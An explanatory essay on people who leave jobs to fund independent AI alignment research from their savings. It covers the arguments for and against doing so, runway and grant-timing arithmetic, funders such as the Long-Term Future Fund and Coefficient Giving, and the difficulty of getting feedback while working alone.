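# Self-funding independent AI alignment research from personal savings

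## What the practice is and the case for it

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Companies, universities, nonprofits and grantmakers pay most of the people who do it. Some people have left ordinary jobs, often in software, to do this research on their own savings, hoping to get a grant or be hired before the money runs out. Nobody appears to have counted how many people do this.

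Self-funding means paying one's living and research costs from one's own savings, and runway is the number of months those savings will last. An independent researcher works outside any employer or university, whoever pays for the research, so many independent researchers are not self-funded. Prometheus, for example, recalls in *Prometheus's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, intending for years to earn enough money first, then quitting a cybersecurity job and accepting a grant in autumn 2022. Upskilling is full-time study to gain research skills rather than produce new results, and people fund it with savings or grants. Doing research as a hobby beside a job takes up evenings and weekends but doesn't use up savings. One person can do all of these within a couple of years.

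Four institutions come up often below. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, specialised in small grants, many of them to individuals. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants before its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they were closing it and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a much larger funder of AI safety work and has also offered individuals money to change careers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

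### Critch's advice

The most direct recommendation to self-fund came from Andrew Critch, who founded the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and was then also helping to run an AI research centre at Berkeley. Critch was too busy to write up his advice, so Raymond Arnold (2018), under the username Raemon, summarised several conversations with him in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*. Arnold had asked what Critch would tell people who wanted to donate to AI safety. As Arnold remembered it, Critch's advice to anyone with enough money to live on for three years was to "quit your job and use the money to fund yourself", study the state of AI full-time, and then choose a way to help and start doing it.

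Arnold found this a little extreme and added caveats that change it a good deal. The savings had to cover three years of comfortable living, though the study itself might take from six months to two years. The rest was a cushion, so that the person would not start worrying about running out of money while still trying to think. Someone who is relaxed with less than a month's expenses in the bank would need less. The person also had to be able to direct their own study towards vague, open-ended goals already, and the advice made most sense for people who were not in the middle of something comparably important.

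The aim was to understand the situation well enough to choose a role in it, which might be managing a project, founding an organisation, persuading officials or directing other people's donations. One reader took the post to mean setting aside three years for AI safety research. Arnold replied, "I specifically am not saying to go into AI safety research", but conceded that the original wording had encouraged that reading.

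Critch described having more urgent work than time to do it, and nobody to delegate it to, because few people understood both the technical theory and the politics between organisations. Developing that understanding takes long, uninterrupted periods of thought, which is the reason for working on it full-time. Critch held that four hours in a row differ in kind from scattered half-hours, that a whole week differs again, and that a day job and money worries both interrupt this thinking. Arnold added that money had become less of a bottleneck than people who had made time to think, so someone planning to donate their savings might do more good by living on them while doing this work.

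A further argument favours savings over a grant. Paying someone to think for two or three years is so expensive that even a major donor can do it only a few times, and the donor has great trouble telling which people to back. Once people hear that a donor is considering it, they seek the money whether or not they are any good. Someone spending their own savings doesn't have to convince a stranger. Critch thought they also benefit regardless, since anyone who expects AI to change the world within a decade or so has selfish reasons to understand it. A commenter under Arnold's post liked the advice to self-fund because the person giving it has less to gain than someone asking for funding.

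This argument is stronger for what Critch proposed than for alignment research itself. A year spent learning to understand AI benefits the person even if nothing else comes of it, whereas a year spent on a mathematical theory of agents that leads nowhere mostly doesn't. Someone also still has to judge whether the researcher is good enough. At first that is the person quitting their job, who knows more about their own ability than any donor does but badly wants the answer to be yes. A year or two later it is an employer or grantmaker deciding whether to fund more work, who can at least look at what the researcher has done instead of judging a stranger's promise.

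### Whom the route selects

Later in 2018 Arnold reposted the piece on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where a commenter objected sharply. The commenter, who admitted to arguing more strongly than they believed, read the advice as a model of how the field should grow, in which people save up a runway, study hard in isolation, do research, post it online and eventually get noticed. They argued that this process selects for people who can accumulate money, have an unusually strong drive to work on safety, and can bear to work alone for a long time. It also requires an ability to turn insight into papers, but that talent counts only in people who meet the other conditions. The field would lose people for whom saving up would mean a large sacrifice, people who get depressed when they work alone on the end of the world, and people who are at first more interested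 in the puzzles than in the danger.

The commenter also complained that much of the field's thinking was not written down, so a researcher who talked to nobody would miss it. Physics and machine learning don't train people this way, and the commenter saw no obvious reason why alignment should. The strongest complaint was about fairness. Moral hazard usually involves a person taking risks at others' expense, but here the individual takes the risk and others get most of the benefit. The commenter thought the community could reduce that risk fairly easily, but was unlikely to do so while it relied on individuals to bear it.

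Arnold conceded much of the criticism. Arnold said the advice was meant for some people at the margin, mainly those who otherwise planned to donate, and that the field as a whole should build up mentorship and training. The time off was for learning the problem, not for writing papers alone. Because mentors were scarce, people who could manage without one had an advantage, which Arnold considered necessary but not ideal.

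That answers the part of the objection about isolation reasonably well, but not the part about money. Arnold's defence of selecting people who can work things out for themselves doesn't justify selecting people with three years of savings. It is hard to think of a justification for that, except that savings let a person start without anyone's permission.

### A field without agreed frames

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth, who was living on grants by then, made a more positive case for working outside institutions. Unlike a mature science, alignment had no paradigm, or shared set of questions, methods and standards, for newcomers to join. Researchers lacked both answers and the right frames for thinking about the problems, so finding those frames was a central part of the job. People who work on an existing agenda take on its frames, but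 independent researchers don't have to. Wentworth argued that the field needed such people because the existing frames were pretty clearly not enough.

Wentworth acknowledges that independent alignment researchers have to spend a lot of effort explaining why they chose their problem and tools, and what success would look like. The essay compares this to optics before Newton, quoting the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and spent much of each book addressing rival schools. Wentworth also warns, borrowing a line from fellow researcher Adam Shimi, that most people who try to take a new direction end up in the most obvious one, where everybody else already is. Wentworth's remedy is to bring in knowledge that others in the field don't have, for example from systems biology or economics.

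This argument is for independence, and it treats savings only as a bridge of some months to a first grant. It also depends on the state of the field in 2021, when Wentworth could describe alignment as largely a problem that hadn't happened yet, on technology nobody had invented. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running monitors on their own systems to guard against loss of control, as Geoffrey Irving (2026) notes in *Reflections on AISI*, an account of two years at the UK's AI Security Institute. The field still has no settled frames. Irving, who is leaving to start an alignment nonprofit, plans a portfolio of bets because no single one is all that likely to work. Irving also writes that "independent research matters", but uses "independent" differently from Wentworth, to mean outside the AI companies, whose safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies. Irving's remedy is a set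 of third-party organisations, with salaries and colleagues.

*How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Neel Nanda, 2025) gives another reason to think a person can get started alone, at least in one branch. It describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, as learnable on one's own, with short feedback loops and modest computing power. For a beginner this may be the better of the two arguments, since a failed experiment exposes a mistake much sooner than a misguided frame does. But 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reports that Nanda attributes the success of an earlier period of independent work partly to luck and doesn't recommend it for everyone. It is unclear who paid for that period.

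Wentworth's enthusiasm worried one commenter, who had once felt the same attraction. The commenter warned that some people long for the imagined lifestyle and the title of independent alignment researcher, and may underestimate the financial risk or the damage to their careers. The commenter advised people to prioritize their own safety net and decide in advance to look for a job if their income hasn't reached a set level after a set number of months. Even then, the commenter recommended trying it only to people confident that failing wouldn't hit them too hard.

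### Keeping the job

Another option is to keep a job, at least for a while, and work on alignment in one's free time. In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies*, Steven Byrnes (2022) describes meeting many undergraduates who wanted to work on AI safety through graduate school, nonprofits, mentorship programmes or courses. Hardly any had considered taking a pleasant job with decent hours, thinking about the problem in their free time, and applying for funding once they had a plan. Byrnes, who got a grant that way, sums up the appeal as "compromises are terrible". A person who needs work that is both important and immediately fundable has to compromise on both. A job provides more time, money and colleagues, but a hobby can be directed more closely at what is important.

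Researchers living on savings have the same freedom from a funder's demands, and many more hours for research. But as the savings run low, they have to start making the same compromise again, producing work that a grantmaker will recognise.

A hobby's lack of an end date is also a weakness. A reader of a draft of Byrnes's essay pointed to people who had spent years on side projects that were going nowhere, and suspected that they would have rightly given up sooner if they had worked on them full-time. Byrnes replied, roughly, that such people should stop and start something else. Byrnes also found that the hobby slowed down whenever the day job involved an absorbing problem, and granted that the whole approach is in some ways "a terrible plan".

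One commenter, a software engineer at a startup, was nearly two years into a job that they disliked and that drained them. They had set out to write a short article extending a published paper, and talked regularly with an alignment researcher about it. Nothing came of it. They put in little time, had little energy when they did, and the paper turned out not to be centrally about AI safety. So they negotiated a raise, kept their living costs down, saved, and were about to quit and live on their savings while doing research. They still recommended trying research as a hobby first, reasoning that failing at something as a hobby doesn't prove one would fail at it as a job. For those who do quit, they suggested at least three months of savings, thought six should be enough and saw little point in more than twelve. That is much less than Critch's three years, but the purposes differ. The engineer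 wanted to test their fit with a job to go back to, while Critch wanted people to be free of money worries altogether.

Others got stuck before that point. In May 2023 a programmer with a computer science degree and a full-time remote job explained on LessWrong why they were not yet a full-time alignment researcher. They had rent to pay, so they needed a grant or a research job. Funders and employers would want evidence of ability that a stranger could judge, but the programmer had no energy left to produce it after work. They also saw a problem with each way of producing it. Publishing original ideas might help somebody build more powerful AI sooner. Public notes on technical reading would show diligence more than talent. Another coding project would take time that might be better spent on research.

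The programmer had also spent what they called an embarrassingly long time trying to become independently wealthy. A commenter objected to the phrase "independently wealthy", saying the useful question was how long one could sustain a given rate of spending. The programmer agreed that the vagueness had cost them time. The correction is helpful because self-funding for a trial period requires savings to cover months of expenses, not a fortune. But another commenter, married with two children, found even grants of six to twelve months far too insecure. The programmer still had the job and was about to join the online part of a MATS stream under Wentworth.

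### Short timelines

Expectations about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most of the work people can, can be a reason for or against self-funding. In 2018, Critch thought that perhaps ten years were left, and saw this as a reason to turn money into time at every opportunity. By May 2026, expected timelines had shortened considerably. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the organisation's podcast that month that some of the forecasters with the best records saw a 10% chance of AI automating AI research that year.

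Todd argued that most people should not think in terms of "three years or nothing", although some conclude that they should act as if the shortest scenario were the true one. A person's ability to help grows with time, perhaps ten- or a hundredfold between a fresh graduate and someone ten years into a government career. Because the leverage of work falls over the same period, the best year to aim for is near the point where the two curves cross, somewhat later than the shortest forecasts. Todd thought established people could reasonably bet on the short scenarios because they have less left to gain from training. They are presumably also more likely to have savings, so the people with the most justification for hurrying are those who can afford to, and who have the most salary to lose.

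Alarm about AI does not have to lead people to quit their jobs, either. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) describes a software engineer who decided it was time to act after their employer told them to stop writing code by hand and leave it to AI. The engineer planned to advocate in their spare time and quadruple their previously modest donations, while keeping their job and leaving their savings untouched.

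Dan MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, made the most careful case for caution, with a model of a senior software engineer, "Alice", who has saved six months of runway to look for an AI safety job. Openings arrive at some average rate, each application has the same chance of success, and if the money runs out Alice returns to the old job. The attempt breaks even when the chance of success per application equals

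(yearly cost of being out of work × discount rate) ÷ (openings per year × yearly gain if the move succeeds).

More savings give Alice a longer runway and make success likelier, but they can't turn a bad bet into a good one. The discount rate, which marks down later benefits, is roughly one divided by the number of years Alice expects the new job to matter. So if AGI seems three years away instead of ten, the required chance of success more than triples, unless work done in those three years is worth correspondingly more. People who urge haste believe it is, and this is their real disagreement with the cautious. With MacKinlay's illustrative numbers, the gamble breaks even although Alice will probably fail, and failure costs about $25,000 that she could have donated to AI safety organisations.

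MacKinlay models self-funding as a job search, so the formula gives no credit for useful work a researcher may produce along the way. MacKinlay admits that it also understates the harm to researchers who may end up with a gap in employment and no old job to return to. The wider conclusion applies more easily to self-funded research: the field gains from many attempts, even when most fail, if a few newcomers are vastly better than the rest, but extra attempts soon become wasteful if newcomers are much alike. Finding out which is true would require data on success rates and on the spread of ability among the people who try, and MacKinlay found neither available.

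## How long savings last and what grantmakers fund

MacKinlay's Alice can spend all six months of runway looking for a job. Someone who hopes to do research until a grant arrives can't plan that way. They need money left over for a job search in case the grant doesn't come, and they have to apply well before the rest is gone. The arithmetic is

usable months = (savings − reserve for a job search) ÷ (monthly living and research costs − side income)

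and the latest safe date to apply for a grant is that figure minus the time the funder takes to decide.

A hypothetical researcher who has $60,000, keeps $15,000 in reserve and spends $5,000 a month has nine months of usable savings. If a funder takes two months to decide, the researcher has to apply by the end of month 7 to get an answer before that money runs out. If the decision takes six months, they have to apply by the end of month 3, with only three months of work to show. Paying for computing power makes both deadlines earlier, and side income makes them later.

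| Change to the example | Usable months | Apply by month (two-month decision) | Apply by month (six-month decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| $500 a month for compute | 8.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| $2,000 a month for compute | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| $1,000 a month of side income | 11.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

The $2,000 is high but plausible. The two founders of Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate safety research, each spent close to that on AI tools every month for part of 2025, though with an investor's money. The table makes side income look better than it is, because earning it takes time away from research.

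The formula also leaves time for only one application, which may be rejected. If funders take two months to decide, someone who first applies in month 3 can be rejected twice and still get a third decision by month 9. The same person would get only one decision by then if funders take six months, unless they apply to several at once.

The $5,000 a month comes from reported figures. *I’m leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a researcher who had nine months of funding thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, settled on that amount as an income and says it sounds like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer. It had to cover social insurance, time off for accounting and taxes, and savings for periods without funding. In 2026 one of Coordinal's founders reported using up the same amount of personal savings each month during six-month grant cycles. The match is partly a coincidence,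 because the first figure was an income and the second was an amount withdrawn from savings. At $5,000 a month, Critch's three years would take $180,000, before any reserve.

Other advice is much stricter about time. In *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?*, mariushobbhahn (2022) asked the EA Forum for examples of failure. One person who replied had quit a job in 2017 to study machine learning. They later advised another career changer to apply for funding as soon as possible and to set a hard deadline for returning to work unless they had made progress that somebody else was excited about. The deadline was preferably under four to six months and certainly under twelve. The advice is sensible, but it leaves no room for a six-month grant decision unless the person applies before quitting.

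Some people try to increase their savings first. One writer on the EA Forum said that they and others were taking odd career and financial risks to become secure enough to work on alignment full-time, and were perhaps too embarrassed to write about it. More cautious people might save for years in a normal job or decide they weren't good enough, which the writer thought was a bad way to choose people for a field that needs caution. A commenter replied that competent people with no experience could get money to learn the field far more easily than the writer supposed, and the writer partly conceded the point. In the example above, a $20,000 gain from such a risk would add four months, but a $20,000 loss would leave only five, less than a slow funder needs to reply.

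### How the Long-Term Future Fund judged a stranger

LTFF was for years the obvious place for such people to apply. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* summarises how Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought about applications for alignment research. An applicant usually needed one of these:

- an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and an honest research strategy
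- a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
- writing online that showed the same understanding and strategy

Good applications were rare, partly because people wrote them as if for an academic committee. Habryka wished they would write as if they were emailing a manager about their plans. Newcomers seldom know anyone the managers trust, so Wentworth expected most of them to rely on public writing, which also helps them make those connections over time.

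Savings often cover the months of preparation before a first grant application. Wentworth could write an application in about a day, but only after doing the reading, working out a strategy and writing posts to explain it. Nobody pays a newcomer for that preparation, so the money comes from a job or from savings. Wentworth got a first grant about a year after quitting a job, and guessed that someone with a similar background who knew from the start what they wanted would need a few months. Even that time could sometimes be shortened because, according to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, the funds occasionally paid for a few weeks of working out what to do next, before a larger application.

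Wentworth also guessed that most people got funded if they could say clearly what the field's most important problems were and how they would solve them. But he was only one successful applicant, and at the time LTFF usually answered within about a month and complained of having too few good projects. Tom Barnes, who has evaluated grant applications, puts more emphasis on references, because evaluators can struggle to check an applicant's claims without them. Barnes also describes the process as extremely noisy, so a single decision is weak evidence of an application's quality, and someone living on savings has good reason to leave time for a second attempt.

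LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them, or 16%. From March 2022 to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878, or 30%. In 2023 it funded roughly 196 of 911, or 22%, after raising its standards because it was short of money.

These percentages cover all applicants, including organisations, people working on pandemics and people asking for a second grant, so they can't be read as a self-funded alignment researcher's chance of getting a grant. The 2023 figure also includes plainly irrelevant applications, and counts withdrawn ones as unfunded even where the applicant had found money elsewhere. Stronger applicants presumably had better chances, but applicants can't judge their own strength from these totals.

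### A bridge to a job, or a career

A first grant doesn't guarantee further funding. Adam Gleave, then an LTFF manager, said in December 2020 that the fund could usefully provide bridge funding for people whom organisations weren't quite ready to hire but probably would within a few years. Gleave was hesitant about a large fraction of people working independently for the long term, because organisations offer structure and mentorship, and preferred to help organisations grow faster. LTFF renewed grants for people who made strong progress, but it was stricter about renewals because it took chances on first grants and could see by then which ones had worked.

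Linda Linsefors, who took part in the same discussion, objected that there weren't enough jobs for this to work, and that even entry-level positions were so competitive that a rejection was little evidence of whether someone could do the research. Linsefors added that the founders of the existing safety organisations had worked without AI safety mentors. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed that there were too few jobs and gave this as one reason for being excited about independent work. Gleave largely agreed about the competition. The remaining disagreement was about what to do with good people who can't find a place, and Gleave's answer depends on organisations growing fast enough to take them.

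Another LTFF manager later denied that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers, saying that hardly any other funder had supported as many. But the manager thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for some people, who could waste their abilities on it and have a bad time.

A critic replied that graduate school was the larger risk, because it can also waste people's abilities and make them miserable, and it lasts five to ten times as long. The critic concluded that a funder should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for it. The manager answered that risk doesn't grow in proportion to time, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. The critic accepted this and suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop whenever they liked and return the rest of the grant. The manager was in fact even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent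 research.

The critic is right that a shorter commitment is easier to abandon, but self-funded researchers risk their savings as well as their time. Doctoral students in technical subjects usually receive a stipend, so they mainly risk their time.

### Less money after FTX

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did the Future Fund, a large grantmaker that depended on its founders' money. LTFF then received more applications while the field had less money, which made each decision harder. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, LTFF's managers reported putting on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund. One applicant commented that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails.

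Bergal, Zhang and colleagues gave a median response time of 29 days for the period that report covered. By September, Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the median at about a month and the average at about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". Some of the delay came from managers holding applications that met the old standard but not the new one while they looked for more money or another funder. A commenter pointed out that even the two-month average included easy decisions. Someone living on savings should therefore plan for a slow decision, since borderline applicants are the most likely to wait and would find it hardest to get another offer.

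Competition had also become stronger. Many people from SERI MATS were applying for money to continue research they had begun there, and LTFF considered those applications better than usual. Applications for independent research were often borderline. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which LTFF published to show donors what more money would fund, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research among its lightly fictionalised borderline cases.

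### LTFF's last two years and its successor

No comparable acceptance rates seem to exist for 2025 or 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, notes that LTFF hadn't posted a payout report in a long time. The fund's *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* offered a fast-track application, but warned that using it lowered the odds of getting funded. EA Funds then stopped processing new grants for two months because of an administrative reorganisation, according to *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*. Anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least 1 August, which was nearly twelve weeks for those who had just missed the deadline.

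After the pause, LTFF gave priority to registered charities and asked individuals to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' page *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*. The same page still described applications as "usually granted within 21 days".

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead explains that some of the most exciting grants, such as grants to individuals, were legally complex for the charity that ran the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and the lead had begun to limit what they would consider. But the lead expected the new fund to keep making such grants, with better processes.

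Individuals can apply to the new fund at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, which would last from two months to two and a half years at $5,000 a month. The fund started with about $1 million, enough to pay sixteen people at that rate for a year if it funded nothing else. EA Funds also argues that the field lacks organisations and already has plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants for developing people. A lone researcher could still get a grant, but is a less obvious priority than someone starting an organisation. The fund promised no decision times, warned that the first months would be slower, and planned to publish its first figures by the end of 2026. Until it does, a careful applicant would use something closer to the six-month column of the table.

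Up to three-quarters of LTFF's remaining money was to go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme started by Habryka that pools money from several donors and also accepts individuals. The programme expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, recommendations were due on 23 October, and further rounds were planned roughly every three months. If later rounds keep to that schedule, someone who just misses a deadline will wait about five months for an answer.

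### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy told applicants that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals, but it ran programmes that individuals could apply to. Its *Request for proposals AI governance*, for instance, was open to people working independently, subject to legal checks before payment. The general target was a decision within eight weeks, though complex proposals could take longer.

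Technical alignment research was harder to get funded at Open Philanthropy, at least in 2023. A grantmaker there who joined Zhang's discussion said it had no open applications for direct AI safety work at the time, and only one person working full-time on technical safety grants. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical research, with $40 million planned, but that call closed in April.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* suits many people who would otherwise live on savings while they learn. It covers independent study and career exploration, for people at any career stage and in any country. Its examples include a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and interpretability projects. The written application is short, with a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, and Coefficient Giving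 aims to review it within six weeks. Applicants can sometimes get the money before they leave their jobs. Alexandra Souly, a past recipient, was still a software engineer at Microsoft when the grant arrived, and used it to quit and take a master's degree.

The programme pays for a transition into a career, not for years of independent alignment research. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* page lists no general programme for individual technical research among its open calls on AI. One call is for founders of new organisations. Another, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, accepts individuals but is "not primarily intended to fund direct work". People can still submit other ideas, but the organisation rarely funds unsolicited proposals. A beginner therefore has a clearer route to Coefficient's money than an independent researcher who has finished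 learning and wants to carry on.

In 2026, AI safety funders were mostly short of people to judge applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and very few advisers who can find and vet projects. More money may therefore do little for an unknown applicant until someone has time to read the application.

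### Whether savings count, and smaller grants

Neither LTFF nor Coefficient Giving appears to have a published rule that counts self-funding for or against an applicant. Self-funded work can help under Habryka's criteria if it produces writing that shows the applicant understands the problem, but such writing would help regardless of who funded it.

It is less clear how remaining savings affect an application. Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference and looks for people "otherwise unable to find sufficient funding". It may turn down someone who has equivalent support from other sources, and it asks grantees to report other income and funding during the grant. The terms don't mention personal savings. It would be odd to count an emergency fund as equivalent support, but an applicant who has years of savings and plans to do the same work anyway has a weaker case that the grant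 would make a difference. Someone in that position would do well to ask before applying.

The terms also do not offer to repay savings already spent. Applicants are asked what a future activity will do for their career. A commenter on the 2025 call for technical research suggested paying for useful results afterwards, when a funder could judge them better. That would suit self-funded researchers well, since they take the risk first, but they can't count on it when budgeting.

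Retroactive funding occasionally happens on Manifund, where people post projects publicly for donors or regrantors (people with a budget to give away at their own discretion) to fund. One project there raised $39,000, mostly as retroactive funding for work on AI safety communications strategy, with some support for a career transition. It's unclear from the listing who paid for that work at the time, and it wasn't alignment research.

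Manifund's greater attraction is speed. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says Manifund can make grants in days, and estimates that it made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025. The average grant was a little under $26,000, which would last about five months at $5,000 a month. Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants that year averaged well over $1 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026, also gives fast grants to individuals and new projects.

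A grant of that size can support a researcher while another funder takes a long time to decide. It can also prolong an attempt that ought to end. The Coordinal founder came to think that grants too small for the work might do net harm by keeping people going without enough money to finish it.

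## Research without colleagues or feedback

Even with enough savings, independent researchers have to choose their own agenda, stay disciplined and catch their own mistakes. Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022) describes an apparent paradox: organisations often want to hire people who can do all that, while people who can't do it yet are unlikely to produce good work alone. The second group would have a mentor to learn from in a PhD or on a research team, so working alone seems to make sense for few people.

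Hobbhahn, who later became chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, had been doing independent research alongside a PhD for about a year and was about to take a six-month break to do the research full-time. The essay doesn't mention who would pay for the break.

Hobbhahn thought independent research still made sense for quite a few people. Students with some research experience can take on a short project outside their main subject. Some people have an agenda that no existing group is pursuing, and can convince a funder that it is worthwhile. Others don't want a full-time job, or want to live in a particular place. One commenter had worked independently because they didn't want to move and few organisations then hired remote workers. There may also not be enough positions for all the good people.

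Most of these exceptions explain why a capable person might not have a job, but they don't help someone who isn't capable yet. Hobbhahn suggests that such a person aim to upskill instead. Many people who asked for advice about doing research realised while talking that they mainly wanted to understand and replicate existing work.

The shortage of positions weakens the paradox most, because it means good people get rejected. Hobbhahn hoped the shortage would be temporary. But according to a commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 EA Forum post, hiring managers and funders told MATS in late 2025 interviews that organisations were hiring only senior people who could work almost unsupervised. As Linsefors argued, when positions are scarce a rejection is weak evidence about ability, and a person working at home may have nobody else to tell them how close they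 came.

### How a typical project shrinks

Hobbhahn guesses that independent projects usually go roughly like this. Somebody excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal. It seems plausible to a person with general knowledge of the field, and a funder pays for the work. The project starts well, then runs into larger obstacles than expected. The researcher reduces the scope, finds the smaller project still too ambitious, and picks one part of the original question. They make some progress on it, but the grant is nearly over, so they publish what they have. Readers are kind about the effort, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

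A supervisor could have helped at almost every step. Someone who had run similar projects might have seen before it began that the plan was too big. At the first obstacle, they might have known whether it was a common bug or the reason nobody had done this before. A supervisor is probably most useful when the project is being repeatedly narrowed, because each cut looks reasonable compared with the previous version. Somebody who remembers why the project seemed worth doing can ask whether the remaining part still is. Hobbhahn notes that a supervisor may also urge a researcher to stop a project that isn't working. He suggests that people without a supervisor ask how likely further exploration is to change their final decision, and drop the project now if it's unlikely.

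The researcher in this story had a grant, whereas someone living on savings doesn't have to show anyone a plan. That may be a small loss, since the funder in the story approved a plan that didn't work, but applying for a grant at least forces people to write one down. The lack of an end date matters more. It gives a researcher the extra weeks needed to finish a write-up, but it also lets them keep narrowing the project. For the hypothetical researcher with nine usable months at $5,000 a month, spending three months trying to rescue a project that should have ended would use up $15,000, a third of the runway.

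### What a lone researcher can find out

A researcher needs to know whether the experiment works, whether the question matters and whether other people value the result. Finding out whether the experiment works often takes only a computer, since failures show up as crashed code or a wrong number in a replication. Judging whether the question matters takes good knowledge of the field, or access to somebody who has it. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay had set out to do something entirely original, then realised they lacked the context to know what was new or which parts would be hard. They learned from the attempt, but it discouraged them and they put off doing more for a long time. Only other people can show whether they value the result, by using the work, hiring the researcher or paying for more.

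Experts also disagree about which questions matter. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) listed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the research that newcomers overrate. The idea behind that work is roughly that many different minds would arrive at the same concepts. A commenter replied that the critiques Ngo cited made the core idea look promising. A beginner who asked both Ngo and Wentworth would presumably have got opposite answers, and would have learned more than by asking only one of them.

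Ngo considered mentors the scarce resource in alignment, and told people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, even if that mentor worked in another field. People occasionally do great work without a mentor, and for those who want to try, Ngo recommended research with fast feedback loops. Ngo also told junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, which they would have to write themselves.

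One reply to Ngo came from a researcher who had quit a job the year before, upskilled for six months and then begun independent research. The details fit Joseph Bloom, who contributed to the same interpretability software, TransformerLens, and who describes in *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio* quitting a job at a biology startup in 2022. Bloom had money from FTX for upskilling, so did not start out self-funded.

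The reply predicts that people will move towards empirical research, especially mechanistic interpretability, once they realise how hard it is to work without feedback. Mechanistic interpretability has the advantages for beginners that Nanda describes. It also has existing tools and examples of projects that somebody has argued are useful, so newcomers have a ready-made reason to think the work matters. The reply recommends avoiding situations where it takes a long time to find out whether something is working, but adds that knowing whether it works is different from knowing whether it's valuable.

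This drift is a problem for Wentworth's case for independence, because it can take years to find out whether a new frame is any good. Someone with no colleagues and nine months of savings has reason to choose a topic with good tutorials instead. But even a successful experiment on such a topic can repeat existing work or address a question that employers are losing interest in. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from academics that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods, and says Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own work in the area.

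Bloom saw that newcomers who do mostly theory can struggle to test their ideas and to get feedback or grants. Those who run experiments without reading much about alignment have trouble explaining why their work is valuable, which makes it hard for them to direct their own research. Bloom's own advantage, according to *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, was being able to do some of both after several years of startup and engineering work. Someone who has just left a software job probably already has the engineering skills and needs more help judging what to work on.

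### Why nobody replies

Publishing work online to get feedback often brings no response. Wentworth explains in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find very promising, partly because explaining what is wrong with a post is a lot of work and partly because there are too many to read. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a post's quality, since the people who could judge it may never have opened it. Wentworth recommends messaging researchers directly, because they are much more likely to give an opinion when asked.

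Strangers who ask are still at a disadvantage. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that picking an acquaintance is "just so much easier" because a random person from the internet has to be vetted first. Academic conferences are more open to strangers, since reviewers have to read what people submit. But even the fastest conferences take about three months, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the review.

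A direct answer can also be wrong. One commenter under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior person at a 2015 workshop told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and two years later the person who had discouraged them admitted the mistake. Another commenter, who had left AI safety for a relaxed and well-paid job in machine learning, wished they had given up earlier. Neither said who had paid for their attempt. The first commenter might have quit too soon if they had heard only one opinion, so it's worth asking several people before making a decision this large.

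### Isolation

Working alone can also damage motivation and mental health, which is a separate problem from bad research. One researcher worked full-time on contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, until September 2023. They came out of it confused about which research would make AI safe. They decided to work out whether MIRI was right that only its kind of research had a chance, and set the end of the month as a deadline to stop and reconsider. They don't say in their retrospective who paid for the months that followed.

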